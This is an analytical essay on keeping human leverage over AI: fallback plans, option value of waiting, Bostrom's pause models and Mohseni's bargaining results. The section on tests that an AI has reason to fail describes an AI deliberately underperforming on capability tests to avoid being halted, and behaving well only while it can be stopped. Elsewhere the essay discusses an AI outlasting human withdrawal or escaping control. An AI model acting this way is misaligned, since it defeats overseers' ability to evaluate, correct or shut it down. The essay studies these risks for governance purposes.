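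Another way is to keep people able to work without AI. Many organisations have a written plan for manual fallback that nobody has tried. A chemical plant's instructions may tell operators to switch to manual control if the AI fails, even though some operators have never run the plant without it. They would still have gauges, alarms and automatic emergency shutdown, but no AI to recommend settings or pick out the few important alarms from hundreds.

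Plant managers who took fallback seriously would decide in advance which events should lead to turning off the AI, and authorise the operators on duty to do so. They might require operators to stabilise the plant within 30 minutes and run it without the AI for 72 hours, then hold drills to test whether they could. Afterwards the AI could return as an adviser while people stayed in control and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

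Suppose such preparations cost 0.5% of output a year and reduce the cost of withdrawal from 20% to 5%. People could then credibly threaten to withdraw over anything worth more than 5%, including control of the courts in the earlier table. But the fallback has to last as long as the dispute. A country that can manage without AI for only 72 hours can survive an outage but not outlast an AI with 18 months of spare parts.

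Spare capacity would help with longer disputes. Besides keeping extra staff, hospitals could use several AI systems that could take over each other's work. If five systems each did a fifth of the work and could each handle a quarter more, people could switch off any one of them and lose very little. Hirschman's small country could protect itself in the same way, by finding other buyers for its tomatoes. Using several systems would not work if all of them had the same fault or cooperated with one another.

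People could also commit themselves in advance, for example with a law that requires power to be cut to any data centre whose AI refuses an inspection. The trigger has to be clear, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the people who would lose out if it were met should not decide whether it has been. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher danger level, because reaching one could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. An outside inspector would have less reason to deny that the trigger had been met.

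Checks are less disruptive if they come before anyone relies on a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that can block a model even from use inside the company. For AI already in use, a government could issue permits that expire every year unless it renews them. Officials would then have to act to keep an AI running, whereas now they have to act to stop it. This would make a threat to withdraw more like Schelling's parked car, though a legislature that depended on AI might renew every permit without reviewing it.

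Karnofsky warns that commitments can also force people to do the wrong thing, because AI changes quickly and nobody can foresee every situation. If a faulty sensor triggered a law that cut off power, people could lose several percent of their output for nothing. A law with many exceptions would avoid this, but it would give an AI more chances to argue that an exception applied. A believable threat could also give an AI a reason to strike first, so people's promise to restore power once the AI complied would have to be just as believable.

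## How should a possible permanent loss be weighed against a certain cost?

It costs hospitals and power companies money every year to keep enough staff to manage without AI, whether or not AI ever turns out to be dangerous. In return, people keep leverage over AI that they might never regain if they lost it.

The simplest way to compare the options is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results for each option. But this leaves out the option to wait, and what people learn in the meantime may be worth more than what they lose by waiting.

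### Option value

Economists first worked out this tradeoff for decisions about developing wild land. Suppose a company wants to dam a valley, and nobody knows how much people will value the valley in 20 years. If the company builds the dam and the valley turns out to be precious, nobody can bring it back. If the company waits, it loses only some years of electricity and can still build the dam if the valley turns out to matter little.

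*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that leaving such a valley alone has an extra value, even for a society that doesn't mind taking risks. This is called option value, the value of keeping a choice open while more information arrives. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

The OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If people could drain the reservoir and restore the valley, they could build the dam first and correct any mistake later. If they would know no more in 20 years than they do today, waiting would only postpone the electricity.

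### A two-period example

Suppose people are deciding whether to let AI become self-sufficient, which would end their leverage. Doing so would gain them 20 if AI is safe and lose them 190 if it isn't. They could instead keep their leverage for one more period, forgoing 10 of the benefit but learning by the end whether AI is safe.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Give up leverage now | 20 | −190 |
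| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 |
| Never give it up | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, giving up leverage now is worth 20(1 − p) − 190p on average. This is positive when p is below about 9.5%, so anyone who compared only "now" and "never" would give up leverage now at any lower risk.

Waiting is worth 10(1 − p), because people then give up their leverage only if they have learned that AI is safe. Giving it up now beats waiting only if p is below 5%. More generally, if waiting forgoes D and dangerous AI would cost L, giving up leverage now is better than waiting when

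p < D / (D + L)

When the chance that AI is unsafe is between 5% and 9.5%, giving up leverage now has a positive average value, but waiting has a higher one. At 7%, giving up leverage now is worth 5.3 on average and waiting is worth 9.3. Waiting forgoes 10 in the 93% of cases where AI is safe, or 9.3 on average, but avoids a loss of 190 in the other 7%, or 13.3 on average.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) compares two ways economists measure the value of waiting. The first is what people gain by waiting instead of committing now, which is 4 in this case. The second, Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value", is what learning is worth to people who wait. It can be large even when waiting is a mistake. For example, at a 3% risk it is 5.7, but people would still do better by giving up their leverage at once.

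The thresholds change with the assumptions:

| Version of the example | Now beats never if p is below | Now beats waiting if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 5% |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 9.5% | any value |
| People can recover 80% of the loss | 34% | 21% |
| Waiting forgoes 15 instead of 10 | 9.5% | 7% |
| Safe AI is worth 40 instead of 20 | 17% | 5% |

If people would learn nothing by waiting and are going to give up their leverage anyway, they should do it now. If they could recover 80% of what they lost, dangerous AI would leave them with a net loss of only 38, and they could accept a much larger risk. So the case for waiting depends heavily on whether any possible route to recovery would work.

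People seldom learn for certain whether an AI is dangerous. Suppose waiting exposes only some dangerous AIs, and people then give up their leverage unless they find a problem. If waiting exposes 80% of dangerous AIs, it is the best choice when p is between about 6% and 21%. If it exposes half or fewer, then for any p, either giving up leverage now or keeping it for good does at least as well as waiting.

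### When withdrawal is irreversible too

People can't undo the loss of their leverage, but withdrawing support from AI would also cause losses they could not recover. Chips would go out of date in idle data centres, research teams would break up, and companies would go bankrupt.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes the same problem in climate policy. A power company that installs equipment to reduce pollution can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, so there is also a reason to act before knowing how much harm they do. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both reasons.

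He gives a numerical example in a later paper, *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001). A policy that ends emissions of a pollutant would cost $2 billion and prevent $2.5 billion of damage on average. In ten years, people will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Waiting until then saves $1.33 billion on average, mainly because they may never need the policy, and adds $1.24 billion of damage. So they should wait, even though adopting the policy now would be better than never adopting it.

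Waiting is only slightly better than acting now, and changing one assumption can reverse that. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, waiting adds $1.49 billion of damage, so acting now is better. Acting now is also better if cancelling the policy would recover 90% of its cost.

For AI, this favours withdrawing in ways that people can undo. A government that stops training runs for six months but leaves the data centres intact can restart them if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so it should be willing to act on weaker evidence than a government that could withdraw only by bankrupting the industry.

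Pindyck's example also explains why doubling the benefit of safe AI did not change the 5% threshold. The value of waiting depends only on the outcome in which people would regret committing too early. People who paid for the pollution policy would regret it if the pollutant turned out to do little harm, just as people who gave up their leverage would regret it if AI turned out to be dangerous. The hope of large benefits from AI is therefore a poor argument against a short wait, unless waiting would lose a large part of those benefits.

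The economist Charles Sims notes that in environmental problems, irreversible spending often matters more than irreversible damage. AI may be different, because people could rebuild data centres and companies within a decade or two but might never regain their leverage.

### Economic models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can each adopt a new technology, which raises productivity but could do harm through misuse. Society learns about the danger over time. In the model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. For example, a country might let AI run warehouses first, hospitals a few years later, and power stations after that.

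Faster progress can be a reason to adopt AI more slowly. Suppose an AI that is twice as productive also does twice as much damage when something goes wrong. If the damage is large, rapid growth increases the harm that could come from relying on AI before anyone knows whether it is safe. Companies won't adopt it at the best pace if other people bear some of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector would help but generally wouldn't solve the problem, because it would treat warehouses and power stations alike.

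Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies pay for harm after it happens is often better than restricting a technology beforehand. Liability lets society use what it has learned by the time the harm occurs. But he also finds that the best approach depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. Liability would work badly for a permanent loss of leverage, because no company could pay for it and there might be no court able to hold the company liable.

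The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers in a 2024 paper how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but has the same small chance of causing extinction every year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarises the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value. People should accept the risk for much longer if each doubling of income is worth as much to them as the last than if it is worth half as much. If AI also helps people live longer, they should accept a much larger total risk.

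Jones assumes a constant annual risk, so in that model people gain nothing by waiting for the AI to become safer, whereas Bostrom's models allow the risk to fall.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would therefore increase their life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was less than 97%. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

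These limits compare launching now with never launching, like the 9.5% in the two-period example. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the wait that gives people the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the annual chance of dying before superintelligence (1 in 40), and m₁ is the annual chance afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. Some of Bostrom's results are:

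| Fall in risk per year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile only if the reduction in the risk of permanent loss from safety research outweighs what people lose by dying in the meantime. If the risk falls each year by a tenth of its current level, people should stop waiting when it reaches about 19%, because another year would then reduce it by only about two percentage points.

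Some of these results are sensitive to the assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is zero. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best wait is zero again.

Bostrom favors quickly building a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then slowing down before deploying it fully. He thinks safety research will go fastest just after such a system is built, because researchers can then study it directly. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If such a system existed today and had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best pause would be about 1.3 years. If the chance were 80%, the best pause would be 6.3 years.

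He also lets people test the system during the pause. A riskier system is more likely to fail each test. Testing lengthened the average wait in four of eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four, because people could go ahead sooner when the results were good. It increased the value of the outcome by less than 4% in every scenario, partly because people could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk using the results.

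Bostrom's slogan supports waiting at the point when people can learn the most, but following it is riskier once leverage is taken into account. In his models, somebody can always order the pause. If companies replaced most human workers with robots before that point, people might have no way to enforce a pause when they reached it. He also counts only a catastrophe that kills people, not one in which they survive without influence.

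In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the faster development that Bostrom mostly favours abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper expected people to quote it in support of acceleration, even though its calculations assume away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

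### Why people might halt a transition that could benefit everyone

People might also halt AI development even when they know exactly what will happen next, because they expect a worse deal once AI is stronger. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) described this commitment problem in their work on conflict. It also explains why people fight early in Goldstein's example, where nobody could make a stronger AI keep its promises.

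Mohseni adds this problem to his bargaining model in Theorem 5. Humans and an AI reach an agreement in the first period. The humans can then halt development and keep that agreement, or let development continue and bargain again with an AI that is more capable and less dependent on them. They halt if they expect the second agreement to leave them worse off than the first.

In one of his examples, the AI begins with a capability of 2 and gives 80% of its weight to human welfare. It leaves people all the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.95, compared with 0.63 before AI. If development continues, its capability rises to 100, and resources become so productive that people need only 30% of them to keep that payoff. If the AI left them 40% and kept the rest, both would be better off than if development stopped.

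But an AI with all the bargaining power and no need for people would not leave them 40%. Their payoff would fall to about 0.13, a fifth of what it was before AI. People who foresee this will halt development, so both sides will miss out on the better deal.

Mohseni calculated how often this happens across 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power:

| AI's alignment (α) | Combinations in which people halt although both sides could gain |
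|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

These figures depend on the values in the example and are not probabilities, but they show that a fairly well-aligned AI can make the problem worse, because it offers people such a good deal at first that they have more to lose by continuing.

If the AI could bind itself to give people a share later, they would never halt development when both sides could do better by continuing. The binding arrangement would have to keep working after the AI could outthink the people enforcing it. The terms would also depend on which side had more bargaining power when they were agreed. Mohseni therefore recommends building such arrangements while people can still halt development.

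### Tests that an AI has reason to fail

Waiting is useful only if people can trust what they learn. Mohseni's Theorem 6 shows how a rule for halting AI can make the evidence it relies on less reliable. If people will halt any AI they know to be highly capable, such an AI does better by deliberately performing badly on tests, as long as its expected gain from being allowed to continue is greater than what it loses by pretending.

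Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI, and evaluators catch 40% of attempts to hide capability. Hiding its capability gives the AI a 60% chance of continuing, so it will hide it if it gives up less than 60 by doing so. An aligned AI would do the same, so hiding capability isn't evidence of bad intentions. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are not too common, because otherwise people would no longer trust a low score.

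A test that caught only 40% of dangerous AIs would make waiting worthless in the two-period example. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. If a highly capable AI could also pass by showing that it was safe, it would have less reason to hide what it could do.

### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could save some of them, delaying it would also cause irreversible losses.

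How much the deaths that occur during a wait count against waiting depends on what people could do if they learned the AI was dangerous. Suppose safe AI would give everyone 1,400 more years of life, dangerous AI would kill everyone, and waiting one year would reveal which kind people had. At current death rates, about 0.75% of people would die during that year.

If people could then repair a dangerous AI immediately, giving up leverage now would be better than waiting only if the chance of danger was below about 0.7%. If they could never repair it and had to do without it, the threshold would be about 19%. The threshold is higher because a warning would save each person an average of only 40 years, since nobody would get the 1,400 years.

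Bostrom's models exaggerate the number of deaths during a short delay. He spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, which gives a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the current rate. If people used the current rate in his formula, and the risk fell by 10% a year, they would wait until the risk reached about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so this correction matters less for long delays.

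The best date also differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want AI soon, while healthy young people can wait longer. Counting people not yet born would favour a longer wait, because they would lose everything if humanity died out but very little if AI arrived 20 years later. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

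### Learning by using AI

People may not be able to learn whether AI is safe without using it. To find out how an AI handles a power grid in a storm, for example, they have to let it work on one. Bostrom favours building advanced AI quickly because he thinks researchers learn more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors.

This is an argument for small trials. Suppose people can learn whether AI is safe in the first period only by giving up a tenth of their leverage. If AI is safe, they gain 1 from the trial and 10 from giving up the rest afterwards. If it is dangerous, they lose 19. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the trial is worth 11(1 − p) − 19p on average. That is better than giving up all their leverage at once if p is above 5%, and better than never giving up any if p is below about 37%.

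The calculation assumes that a tenth of the exposure brings a tenth of the loss. This might be true of a trial in one city's warehouses, but not of a trial that let an AI copy itself onto computers outside its developers' control, because that trial alone might be enough to bring about the whole loss. A small trial could also mislead people if the AI behaved well only while they could still stop it.

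In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to AI law. Governments that act too early may stifle useful technology or lock in bad rules, while those that act too late may no longer be able to do much. The paper argues for building the capacity to govern AI now, whether or not transformative AI turns out to be dangerous. A government that hires inspectors this year wastes their salaries if it never needs them, but it can still choose strict or light rules later.

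### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the loss L is large enough, the formula can justify almost any wait. Suppose someone includes all the people who might ever live and sets L at 10 million instead of 190. Giving up leverage now would then beat waiting only if the chance of danger were below one in a million. No test could show that an AI was that safe, so anyone following the formula would wait forever.

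Not building advanced AI could also lead to an enormous loss. A pandemic or war that AI could have prevented might wipe out humanity, and future generations would lose just as much. When both mistakes could end humanity, the losses are similar in size, so people have to compare the probabilities. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers people face while they wait. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

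This reply is weaker against a short wait, because few other dangers could end humanity within a year or two. A short wait can also be justified without an enormous loss. With a loss of 190, the case holds for anyone who thinks the chance of danger is above 5% and expects to learn whether the danger is real. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million and still wants to wait is relying entirely on the size of the loss, and none of these models can show how much weight that deserves.

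### False alarms

People might also halt AI that is safe. In the two-period example, they lose 10 if a false alarm delays safe AI by one period and 20 if it leads to a permanent ban. Both losses are far smaller than the 190 saved by preventing a disaster, so preventing one disaster is worth many false alarms. Suppose the chance of danger is 7% and a test catches every dangerous AI, but people permanently ban any AI that fails. Waiting is still better than giving up leverage now as long as the test wrongly fails fewer than 43% of safe AIs.

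The example leaves out how a false alarm affects later decisions. Bostrom warns that people who think a pause was pointless will be less willing to pause again when it matters. A pause could also move research to less careful countries or into military programmes. If chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance in a dangerous leap when the pause ended. These effects could turn a minor mistake into a serious one, and nobody has measured them.

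A temporary halt could also become permanent by accident, because officials might put off ending it each year. Bostrom prefers a pause by whichever company is ahead, since it ends when a rival catches up, but leading companies are only a few months ahead of their competitors. A government could instead set an end date and require fresh evidence for any extension. Annual permits would make a threat to withdraw more believable, but they would also increase the risk of an accidental permanent halt, because a deadlocked parliament might fail to renew a safe AI's permit and so shut it down for good.
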